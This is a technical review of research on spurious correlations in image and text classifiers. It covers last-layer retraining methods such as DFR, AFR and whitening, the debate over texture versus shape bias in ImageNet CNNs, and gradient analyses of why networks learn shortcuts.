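On this account, the gain in worst-group accuracy came from group balancing that happened without group labels. In CelebA, blond men are 0.9% of the training images. Giving the blond and non-blond classes equal weight raises their share to 2.9%, because it triples the weight of every blond person. MultiNLI already has equal classes, which fits the finding that class balancing changed nothing there. The comparison network was also weak. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by drawing examples from the rare class more often, which can badly damage worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments when all the layers are training. Refitting a linear layer on fixed activations avoids the damage. For Waterbirds, the main class-balanced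 result used validation images, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, also balances groups indirectly. It refits the last layer on held-out data that are as imbalanced as the training set, but gives example $i$ the weight

$$\omega_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{\sum_{j}\beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}}.$$

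Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct class, and $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$. $\gamma\ge 0$ controls how strongly the weights favor examples that the network got wrong. At $\gamma=0$, AFR reduces to class balancing. At $\gamma=4$, an example with $\hat p=0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with $\hat p=0.9$. Since the network makes most of its errors on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong class, the extra weight goes largely to the minority groups.

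Group balance explains why the new weights differ from the old ones, but retraining still needs a feature that the last layer can decode. If a Waterbirds encoder responded only to the background, waterbirds on land and landbirds on land would produce the same distribution of activations, and any last layer would call the same fraction $a$ of each group "waterbird". It would be right about a fraction $a$ of the first group and $1-a$ of the second, so worst-group accuracy could not exceed 50%, even with perfectly balanced data. Worst-group accuracy above 90% therefore requires an encoder that distinguishes the birds. Hill and colleagues also assume that the encoder represents the intended feature, and they point out that there is still no substantial theory of why standard training should produce such an encoder.

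Rescaling the activations can also change the weights, without balancing the groups. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) fitted last layers to class-balanced data in which the shortcut still predicted the label, and changed only the scaling of the activations. A common penalty on the sum of the squared weights favors activations that vary a lot. If a shortcut activation ranges over ±10 and an intended one over ±1, moving the score by one takes a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut activation and 1 on the intended one, so the penalty is 100 times larger for using the intended one. Whitening removes this advantage by making the activations uncorrelated and giving each a variance of one.

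Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also raised it significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. It changed neither the encoder nor the group proportions, so the improvement on Waterbirds had to come from information about the birds already in the activations. The method assumes that the shortcut lies in the directions of greatest variance, and Holstege and colleagues think this may not hold for negation words.

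### Dependence on the shortcut after retraining

High worst-group accuracy does not mean that the new last layer ignores the shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined this with a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training set, 46% of the benign cases have a colored patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To get malignant cases with patches, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

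| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues' results are weak evidence that DFR repaired a shortcut. They emphasize the 21-point gain on malignant lesions without a patch, which had been the worst group. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by 17 points, so the average of the two rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Most of that change looks like a lower threshold for calling a lesion malignant. Before retraining, adding a patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, though it should have lowered accuracy if the classifier took patches as a sign of a benign lesion. The original errors may have come more from the shortage of malignant cases, which made up 1,914 of about 16,400 training images. Accuracy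 after DFR was also much higher on images with a patch than on images without one. Traces of the pasting could be one reason, since only the malignant images have pasted patches.

Le and colleagues base their own conclusion on the last layer's weights and on maps of which image regions the activations respond to. DFR set 96% of the weights to zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds, and the discarded activations included some that responded mainly to patches. Of the activations with large weights, some responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when there was one. Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not extend to other datasets. The logistic regression failed to pick out the pure lesion activations, and they leave open whether the regression or the encoder caused this.

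Chew and Wang measured the remaining dependence more directly on the Dominoes images, where the photograph is the intended feature and the digit is the shortcut. They replaced one half of the image at a time with the same half of another image, and recorded how much the output changed. With $E_{\text{core}}$ for the change after replacing the photograph and $E_{\text{spu}}$ for the change after replacing the digit, their measure is the average over images of

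$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}}+E_{\text{spu}}}.$$

The network scored 69.9% after standard training and 81.6% after DFR. A network trained on data without the shortcut scored 95.6%, so DFR closed less than half of the gap.

This seriously limits DFR as a repair, but it is not evidence that the intended feature is absent. Dependence on the shortcut lowers accuracy on the groups where the shortcut misleads, so it cannot cause high accuracy there, and removing it should raise accuracy further.

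### Information lost before the last layer

DFR uses only the encoder's final output, so a network with a low DFR score may still have computed the intended feature in an earlier layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations at each layer of frozen networks. On handwritten digits whose color serves as the shortcut, the best earlier layer of a ResNet-18 beat the final encoder output by 16.8 points. The gap was 6.3 points on a version of CelebA with several shortcuts. There was almost no gap on Waterbirds, where the final output scored 93.9% and the layer before it 94.0%.

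Using an earlier layer gave larger gains on Waterbirds and the version of CelebA with several shortcuts when Uselis and Oh fitted the classifiers to the original training data, in which the shortcut still predicted the label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 79.4% at the final output to 87.1% at the best earlier layer on Waterbirds, from 20.8% to 46.0% on that version of CelebA, and from 56.0% to 82.0% on ordinary CelebA. The gain on colored digits shrank to about 7 points. They chose the best layer with validation data whose group proportions differed from those in training, so the method uses some outside information.

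To explain the pattern, they compared the distances between training and test images from the same group with the distances among the training images. For minority groups in CelebA, these distances differed most at the final output. This fits the earlier finding that an encoder's activations for rare images it has fitted do not reliably predict its activations for new ones, and suggests that the problem is less severe in earlier layers.

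In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) combined the activations from every layer of a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way into one list and fitted a linear classifier to it on balanced data. A penalty pushed the weights of unhelpful features toward zero. They then fitted a final classifier to only the features with the largest weights. Compared with DFR, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, a medical image dataset, but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The HAM10000 gain is no larger than the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from late layers, so for these datasets the final output seems to have retained most of what was useful.

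In Chew and Wang's networks, much of the loss came from averaging over the positions in the image. They call their weighted alternative deep attention reweighting. If $A_{jp}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at position $p$ and there are $P$ positions, the ordinary network and the modified one compute

$$h_j=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}A_{jp}\qquad\text{and}\qquad h_j=\sum_{p}a_{jp}(A)\,A_{jp}.$$

The weights $a_{jp}$ come from a small attention module that takes the activations as input, so they can change with the position of a bird or a photograph in the image. With the rest of the network frozen, the share of the output change due to the photograph rose to 95.2% on Dominoes. On all six datasets compared, accuracy on the groups where relying on the shortcut gives the wrong class was 1 to 4 points higher than with DFR.

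The method brought no gain on colored digits, where the color and the shape occupy the same positions, so no weighting of positions can separate them. Uselis and Oh found a large gain on this kind of image when they read earlier layers. The two studies used different setups, but their results suggest that networks can lose an intended feature in more than one place.

An attention module is also more flexible than a linear layer, so it might learn part of the intended feature from the balanced data instead of finding it in the frozen network. To check this, Chew and Wang retrained the last convolutional layer and the last layer, which together have more weights than the attention module. On SpuCo Animals, this performed only modestly better than DFR and worse than the attention method. Flexibility alone therefore does not explain the gain, although the comparison cannot be used to determine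 how much of the feature the module computed itself.

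## Reading shape from networks that classify by texture

Researchers planted the shortcut in Waterbirds deliberately, but the pretrained networks that most DFR experiments start from may already have learned one that nobody planted. In a photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both identify the animal, and networks trained on ImageNet seem to rely mainly on the fur. People rely on the outline, so studies usually treat shape as the intended feature and texture as the shortcut. These terms fit more loosely here than in Waterbirds, because nobody who labeled ImageNet specified either feature, and fur is good evidence of a cat in almost any real photograph.

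### Cue-conflict images and shape bias

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether shape or texture decides the label by making images in which the two conflict. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and airplane, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette, and texture as a region whose statistics are about the same everywhere, such as elephant skin or a picture full of bottles. A style-transfer program then merged an object picture with a texture picture by adjusting an image until its activations in a pretrained network matched the layout of the object picture and the overall statistics of the texture picture.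 The full set has 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant.

Shape bias is the share of shape choices among all the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue. People who saw each image for 300 milliseconds had a shape bias of 95.9%. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 42.9% for AlexNet, an older network with far fewer layers.

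Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people, but a network trained only on photographs may fail on drawings simply because they look so different. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs.

The same team then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which mostly preserved shapes but made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can evidently classify by shape. The result does not show whether the original network, trained on ordinary photographs, already represented shape.

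Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced the bias mostly to the training images. In one test with large letters made of small copies of another letter, both AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Engineers usually train ImageNet networks on random crops, which can remove most of an object's outline while keeping plenty of its texture. When Hermann and colleagues used larger crops, distorted the colors, added blur and noise, and trained for longer, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

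### Probing AlexNet and ResNet-50 for shape

Hermann and colleagues also asked whether texture-biased networks lack shape information or give it too little weight. They froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on central crops of ImageNet photographs, ran both on the cue-conflict images, and fitted linear probes to the activations, one to predict the shape category and another to predict the texture category. Chance accuracy is 6.25% because there are 16 categories. The table compares the probes' accuracy with the percentage of cue-conflict images that each network itself labeled by shape or by texture.

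| Network and probed layer | Probe, shape | Probe, texture | Network's label, shape | Network's label, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 77.9 | 65.6 | 19.3 | 32.1 |
| ResNet-50, before the final averaging | 66.2 | 80.9 | 15.7 | 44.9 |

Another ResNet-50 in the same study, also trained on central crops, labeled 16.3% of the images by shape, so the low figure is not unique to one network. In AlexNet, shape was even easier to read than texture.

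The 15.7% and 66.2% figures come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much shape information ResNet-50 leaves unused. The probe was trained on cue-conflict images labeled by shape, where texture doesn't predict the label, so training reduced the weight it gave to texture. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree, so its training didn't determine which to follow when they conflict. It also classified images into 1,000 classes, which Hermann and colleagues then merged into the 16 categories.

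A linear readout of this layer can follow shape on 18% of the cue-conflict images or on 78%, depending largely on the images used to train it. The lower figure comes from Hermann and colleagues, who fitted a linear classifier to the same layer of another AlexNet using ordinary ImageNet photographs. It gave 18.2% of the cue-conflict images their shape label and 36.5% their texture label, close to AlexNet's own results. DFR also depends on the data used for fitting, since a new last layer helps only when the held-out data are better balanced than the training data.

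The way Hermann and colleagues divided the images probably made shape look easier to read relative to texture than it was. In each of five splits they held out one object picture and one texture picture, apparently for every category, and about 40% of the images went into the test set. This is the share to expect if an image went there whenever at least one of its two sources was new, since

$$1-\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}=0.4.$$

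In that case, only a quarter of the test images contained a new object picture, while five in six contained a new texture picture. The shape probe could often have succeeded by recognizing a particular cat that had appeared in its training images with other textures. This still requires activations that preserve the cat's contours when its texture changes, but it is easier than recognizing a new cat. The comparison between 77.9% and 65.6% is therefore unreliable, though both are so far above 6.25% that shape is clearly decodable.

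Texture dominates the distances between activations. When Hermann and colleagues classified each cue-conflict image by its five nearest neighbors among the final activations of a ResNet-50, the result matched the image's texture 60.5% of the time and its shape 4.3% of the time. These distances depend most on the directions along which the activations vary most. A linear probe can put large weights on directions that contribute little to the distances, so it can recover shape information that a nearest-neighbor method almost entirely misses.

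Shape became harder to read after the last convolutional layer. Accuracy fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers and, in ResNet-50, when the network averaged each feature over all positions in the image. The 66.2% was measured before that step, so ResNet-50's last layer never receives the activations that the probe used. Averaging had a similar effect in Chew and Wang's networks, where it merged responses to a digit with responses to a photograph.

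### Where and when networks encode shape

The drop in the late layers seems to conflict with *Shape or Texture*, in which Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) concluded that networks encode shape largely in their last few layers. In the first of their two methods, they repainted photographs in five textures each and paired images that shared either the object or the texture. A neuron that encodes shape should respond similarly to the same horse in two textures. They scored neurons by how strongly the responses to the two images in a pair correlate, and used the total scores to estimate the shares of neurons that encode shape and texture.

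For the second method, they froze the network and trained a small convolutional readout to mark which pixels of an ordinary photograph belong to an object. Another readout also had to label each pixel with the right class. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes. The table gives both kinds of result for the five stages of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

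| Stage | Shape neurons (%) | Texture neurons (%) | Silhouette score | Score with classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 42.2 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 40.2 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 39.5 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 37.9 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 33.8 | 70.6 | 50.9 |

The silhouette score stops rising at the fourth stage, while the score that also requires the class keeps rising. A larger readout on the fifth stage reached 79.8 for silhouettes, compared with 82.2 when Islam and colleagues trained the whole network for the task. Random weights gave 58.0, so a good part of the silhouette score requires no training of the encoder. With the same readout, the score that also requires the class depended much more on training, at 61.6 for the ImageNet network and 6.0 for random weights.

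The shares of neurons are weaker evidence. The same method finds 13.5% shape neurons at the fifth stage of a network that only processes patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so cannot represent an object's overall form. ResNet-50's 17.0% is not far above that.

Networks acquired most of this information early. After 10 of the 90 passes through the training images, the silhouette score had reached 97% of its final value and the score with classes 88%. Texture bias therefore doesn't come from stopping training before the network has learned to represent shape.

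The conflict over late layers is mostly explained by the teams measuring different layers. Islam and colleagues stopped at the fifth stage, the last convolutional one, while Hermann and colleagues found their drop later, in the averaging step and the fully connected layers. The teams also defined shape differently. Islam and colleagues required a readout to put an object's silhouette in the right place without naming its category, whereas Hermann and colleagues asked for the category. Averaging over positions necessarily destroys the silhouette, but it can leave enough information to tell a bottle from a cat.

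Even the silhouettes depended partly on texture. On repainted photographs, the ImageNet network scored only 45.7 for silhouettes and 8.5 for silhouettes with classes, while a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 60.3 and 26.4. The readouts had learned from ordinary photographs, which may explain some of the difference, but a silhouette read from an ordinary photograph still may not represent shape independently of texture.

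### A new last layer for stylized images

The developers of DFR also tested whether a new last layer would make an ImageNet network classify by shape. They fitted the layer to the activations of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using Stylized-ImageNet alone or together with the original photographs. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of networks in which every layer was trained on the same images.

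| Layers trained after ImageNet, or from scratch | Images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original network) | Ordinary | 21.4 | 76.0 |
| New last layer only | Stylized | 34.0 | 65.1 |
| New last layer only | Both | 30.6 | 74.5 |
| All layers | Stylized | 81.4 | 60.3 |
| All layers | Both | 34.7 | 74.6 |
| All layers | Both, then ordinary | 20.5 | 76.8 |

Refitting the last layer on stylized images raised shape bias by 12.6 points, about a fifth of the 60-point gain from training every layer on them. On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer of a pretrained network did slightly better than Group DRO, which retrains every layer. The encoder evidently matters much more for shape bias than it does on Waterbirds, and the probe's 66.2% would have poorly predicted what a new last layer could do.

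The 34.0% figure may understate how much shape the encoder represents, for two reasons. First, the last layer receives averaged activations, which have already lost some shape information. Second, stylized images are an imperfect substitute for balanced data. Balanced Waterbirds images contain the same kinds of background that mislead the classifier, but stylized images have the textures of paintings. An activation that responds to elephant skin may rarely be strong on stylized images, in which case training does little to reduce its weight in the new layer, even though elephant skin is what misleads the network on a cue-conflict image.

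ImageNet accuracy fell by 11 points, compared with about 4 points for mean accuracy on Waterbirds. Texture helps identify objects in ordinary photographs, so a classifier that stops using it does worse on most images. Adding ordinary photographs to the new layer's training set avoided most of the loss but kept more of the texture bias. Training all the layers on both kinds of image had the same effect, with a shape bias of 34.7%, barely above what the new last layer achieved alone.

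The last row of the table is harder to interpret. This network learned from both kinds of image, then trained a little longer on ordinary ones, and ended with about the same shape bias as the original. Yet when Geirhos and colleagues used such a network to locate objects in photographs, it scored 75.1, compared with 70.7 for a standard one. The DFR team suggested that it had learned better shape features but that its last layer still gave more weight to texture. That could be right, but Islam and colleagues got slightly worse silhouettes from a network trained this way than from a standard one (77.8 against 79.8), so the better object detection could have some other cause.

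In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) raised shape bias without retraining. In each channel of a chosen layer, they kept only the strongest responses across the image and set the rest to zero. With 10% or 20% of the responses left, pretrained versions of AlexNet and VGG16 (another older network) had at least as much shape bias as the best vision transformers in the comparison. The later weights were unchanged, which suggests that these networks could already use shape once texture competed with it less.

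However, shape bias is a ratio, and it rises when texture recognition gets worse. Suppose a network labels 15% of the images by shape and 45% by texture, for a shape bias of 25%. If texture matches fall to 15% and nothing else changes, shape bias doubles to 50%, though the network recognizes no additional shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that a network can't pass just by getting worse at texture. The test uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, arranged in one order to depict a wolf, say, and in another to depict an elephant. A network gets credit only if it names both animals. Training on stylized images and keeping only the strongest activations, as Li and colleagues did, both raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on this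 score. So Li and colleagues' method may mostly suppress texture, and the rise in shape bias is at best weak evidence that the network had a good representation of an object's overall form.

### Objections to the texture-bias finding

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that these networks have a texture bias. They make three criticisms of the cue-conflict experiment. The texture in its images includes color and pieces of local shape, so a "texture" answer may rest on either. The texture fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more area than the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that show each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them toward shape.

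Good independent evidence supports the complaint about area. When Doshi and colleagues removed the texture from the background but left it on the object, shape bias rose consistently across 86 networks. For standard networks, the increase was about as large as the one from training on stylized images. The object's shape was equally visible in both versions, so a measure of how well a network handles shape should hardly have changed.

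Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the images are hard to read. When they let ImageNet networks answer with any class, convolutional networks named the shape correctly on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's agreement was 0.73 on the shapes but only 0.29 on the textures. Hermann and colleagues had already noted that people told to name the texture were correct only 14.2% of the time. A probe that reads "texture" with 80.9% accuracy is therefore picking up something that people mostly cannot identify as the texture of a given object.

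Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs, instead of using images whose shape and texture conflict. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each network kept, alongside human results.

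| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |

A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and only 28% without local shape. Losing local shape reduced accuracy more than losing texture did for 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

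Two features of the method exaggerate the contrast. First, shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces. When Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines of an 8 by 8 shuffle on an otherwise intact image, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy, compared with 7% after the full shuffle. The lines alone therefore accounted for about half the damage, although they also interrupt some real contours. Second, the treatments differ in strength. By the team's own measures, at nearly the same settings, the filter left about 52% of an image's texture, while shuffling left 18% of its shape. If the filter removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffle removes shape, a network might well lose much more than 20% of its accuracy. These results are strong evidence that ResNet-50 uses local shape, but weaker evidence that it uses texture less.

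If Burgert and colleagues are right, part of the gap between what these networks represent and what they use to classify remains. On cue-conflict images, a probe reads the shape category from ResNet-50 with 66.2% accuracy, while the network follows shape on 15.7% of them. Those figures don't depend on whether the winning cue is texture, color or local shape spread over the background. But the stronger claim that ImageNet networks represent shape and leave it unused would be wrong, because they use local shape heavily on ordinary photographs. The probe may well be reading local shape too, since Kim and colleagues found that success on the shape cue tracks success on edge drawings and not on silhouettes. The network would then resemble the earlier toy classifier with the score $4s+1c$, in that shape would contribute to every score and lose only when a stronger cue points the other way.

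Global shape is a better candidate for a feature that a network represents but hardly uses. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when each image was cut into nine pieces and shuffled, and Islam and colleagues recovered silhouettes from a network of the same type. But they used activations that still have spatial positions, which the network averages away before its last layer, and recovering a silhouette is not the same as recovering a category. Hermann and colleagues did recover categories with a probe, but their results don't distinguish an object's overall form from its local contours. Fitting a probe to pairs like the wolf and the elephant would separate form from contours, since both pictures contain exactly the same patches.

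## When the intended feature is kept and when it is lost

ImageNet is poorly suited to studying why a network keeps or loses a feature, because researchers don't control how well shape and texture predict its labels. With artificial datasets, they can choose the features, how often each one matches the label, and how hard each one is to compute. Two studies of this kind seem to contradict each other. In a 2020 study, networks failed to represent a feature that predicted the label well. In a 2022 study, Kirichenko and colleagues recovered the intended feature from networks whose answers did not depend on it at all.

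### What an untrained network already represents

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) first fitted linear probes to networks with random weights. Some images showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Accuracy was about 25% for an untrained ResNet-50. Other images showed a colored, textured shape. Color was the easiest of these three features to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

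The same network before training is a better baseline for probe accuracy than chance, because its random filters still respond differently to different images, and a layer has enough activations for a probe to find a useful combination. Hermann and Lampinen call a feature "suppressed" if training makes it harder for a probe to decode.

Training networks to classify by one feature partly suppressed other features that were unrelated to the label, though probes could still read them above chance. Training sometimes also suppressed a feature that predicted the label perfectly. In AlexNet, this happened to shape when color also predicted the label perfectly, and to texture when shape did. Before training, probes could read color best, then shape, then texture, and the trained networks favored the features in the same order.

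### An easy feature that displaces a more reliable one

For a harder case, Hermann and Lampinen used 32-bit inputs instead of images. The first 16 bits contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 contained a hard feature: whether the first two of those bits differ. This operation, called XOR, requires a hidden layer. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples, and the easy feature matched it in 50% to 100%, depending on the run. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then measured its reliance on each feature with test data in which the other feature didn't predict the label.

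When the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one. This was a mistake even by the standards of the training data. The two features err independently, so when they point to different labels, the hard one is right in

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.2}{0.9\times 0.2+0.1\times 0.8}\approx 69\%$$

of cases.

Linear probes could decode the hard feature from the last hidden layer only when the network relied on it. Because a linear probe can miss a feature of this kind, Hermann and Lampinen also trained nonlinear probes, each with a hidden layer of 64 units, on 2,048 examples. These were only slightly more accurate, and their accuracy also dropped sharply as the easy feature became more predictive.

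The network never learned to compute the hard feature. Probes couldn't read it before training either, so training didn't remove it. A probe could still recover a single input bit with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature it belonged to was useless. If a probe could read both XOR bits that well, with independent errors, it would get the XOR right $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time.

### Digits stacked on harder images

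Kirichenko and colleagues used the Dominoes dataset, whose images have a top and a bottom half, like the stacked images Shah and colleagues had used. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1, which serves as the shortcut. The bottom half is the intended feature and always matches the label. It is a handwritten 7 or 9 in one version of the dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or a truck in the third. The researchers trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on each version, with the shortcut matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images, and then fitted a new last layer to balanced data.

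At 100% correlation between the halves, worst-group accuracy before refitting was 0% in all three versions because the networks followed the top digit whenever the halves disagreed. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed digits or clothing, but much less accurately when it showed cars and trucks. At 99% and 95% correlation, it could classify all three almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

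A control experiment in the appendix makes the successes at 100% look less impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits only, without the intended half, and then fitted a last layer to classify that half.

| Intended half | Network trained on the top digit only | Network trained on both halves, 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Digit (7 or 9) | 92.5% | 99% |
| Clothing (coat or dress) | 92.1% | about the same |
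| Photograph (car or truck) | 61.4% | about the same |

Filters that tell a 0 from a 1 evidently also work quite well on coats and dresses. When the halves agree perfectly, only the version with 7s and 9s gives clear evidence that the network learned something about the intended feature from the training data. At 99% and 95% agreement, the networks beat the control in all three versions, which is much better evidence of learning.

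A second experiment shows the decline in finer steps. The images were handwritten digits in five classes, and each digit's color usually matched its class. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for a small convolutional network.

| Color matches the class in | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.1 | 66.0 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After refitting the last layer | 93.8 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

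With no correlation, standard training reached 94.5%. The network's own answers deteriorated at much weaker correlations than its encoder did. At 95% agreement, the network misclassified more than half of the worst group, while the new last layer lost only 3 points compared with uncorrelated data. The 77.3% at perfect agreement is harder to interpret. It is far above the 20% expected from guessing, but there is no control for this dataset, and much of that accuracy might be possible even with an untrained network.

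### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies agree more than they seem to. Both found that when two features are perfectly predictive, the encoder can represent the harder one poorly. A feature can also be suppressed by Hermann and Lampinen's measure and still be decodable by Kirichenko and colleagues', because the first compares a trained network with its untrained state and the second measures how accurate a new last layer can be.

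The XOR experiment is the real conflict, because the easy feature was wrong in a fifth of the examples and the network still failed to learn the hard one. Kirichenko and colleagues respond that such cases can be constructed, but that networks learn the intended feature well in many practical cases. That is fair, but they don't identify which property of the constructed case matters, and at least three could. First, the hard feature was wrong 10% of the time, whereas the bottom half of a domino never is. Second, the network had only 256 examples. Third, learning part of XOR doesn't help, because knowing one of the two bits leaves the answer at 50/50, while even a crude detector of truck-like edges helps a little.

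*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) provides evidence that the third property isn't enough by itself. The intended feature was also a parity (the product of several ±1 bits, which extends XOR to more inputs), and the shortcut was a parity of fewer bits. The intended feature always matched the label, and the network trained on new examples at every step. Under these conditions, the network eventually fitted the intended feature perfectly, even when the shortcut matched the label 99% of the time. A simpler or more reliable shortcut only slowed this down. With a limited dataset, however, slower learning led to worse final performance.

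### Why a few counterexamples matter so much

The earlier toy classifier shows where the pressure to learn the intended feature comes from. Let its score be $as+bc$, where the intended feature $c$ always equals the label and the shortcut $s$ equals it in a fraction $r$ of the training examples. The remaining examples are counterexamples to the shortcut. Multiplying the score by the label gives $a+b$ on an ordinary example and $b-a$ on a counterexample, so the average logistic loss is

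$$L=r\log\!\big(1+e^{-(a+b)}\big)+(1-r)\log\!\big(1+e^{a-b}\big).$$

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the negative slope of the loss. With $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the slopes are

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=r\,\sigma(-(a+b))+(1-r)\,\sigma(a-b),$$

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=r\,\sigma(-(a+b))-(1-r)\,\sigma(a-b).$$

Each $\sigma$ is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label, on ordinary examples in the first term and on counterexamples in the second. The upward push on $b$ is therefore the average probability the classifier gives to the wrong label. Counterexamples push $b$ up and $a$ down.

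At $a=4$ and $b=1$, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 0.7% on ordinary examples and 95% on counterexamples. If $r=0.95$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $b$ has a magnitude of about 0.054, and the counterexamples contribute 88% of it although they make up 5% of the data. If $r=1$, there are no counterexamples and the magnitude is 0.007.

When $r<1$, continued training corrects the toy model. The difference $a-b$ shrinks at the rate $2(1-r)\sigma(a-b)$, which never reaches zero, so $b$ eventually overtakes $a$. When $r=1$, both weights receive the same update, so the difference stays at 3 and the classifier mislabels every later counterexample. This matches the 0% worst-group accuracy on Dominoes at perfect agreement.

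Real networks differ from the toy in that they must first learn to compute $c$. The signal that reaches the encoder weights responsible for $c$ is the classifier's error multiplied by $b$, so the encoder improves $c$ slowly as long as the last layer gives it little weight. A network that finds the shortcut first also removes much of the error that would have driven this learning. Qiu and colleagues calculated how much. Suppose that a network has learned the best rule based on the shortcut alone, which in the toy means $b=0$ and $a=\log\frac{r}{1-r}$. The push on $b$ is then $2r(1-r)$, compared with $\tfrac12$ if there were no shortcut, so learning of the intended feature slows by a factor of

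$$4r(1-r).$$

This is 0.19 at $r=0.95$ and 0.04 at $r=0.99$. At 99% agreement, the network initially learns the intended feature 25 times more slowly, but a long enough training run can make up for this. Kirichenko and colleagues trained their Dominoes networks for 500 passes through the data.

The same loss explains why networks keep using the shortcut after they have learned the intended feature. Qiu and colleagues write that the best value of $a$ goes to zero as $b$ grows without limit. That seems to be a mistake, because minimizing the loss for very large $b$ gives $a=\tfrac12\log\frac{r}{1-r}$, or about 1.5 at $r=0.95$. The nonzero value also better fits their experiments, where at high agreement rates the shortcut stayed readable and the last layer kept its weights on it, even after long training.

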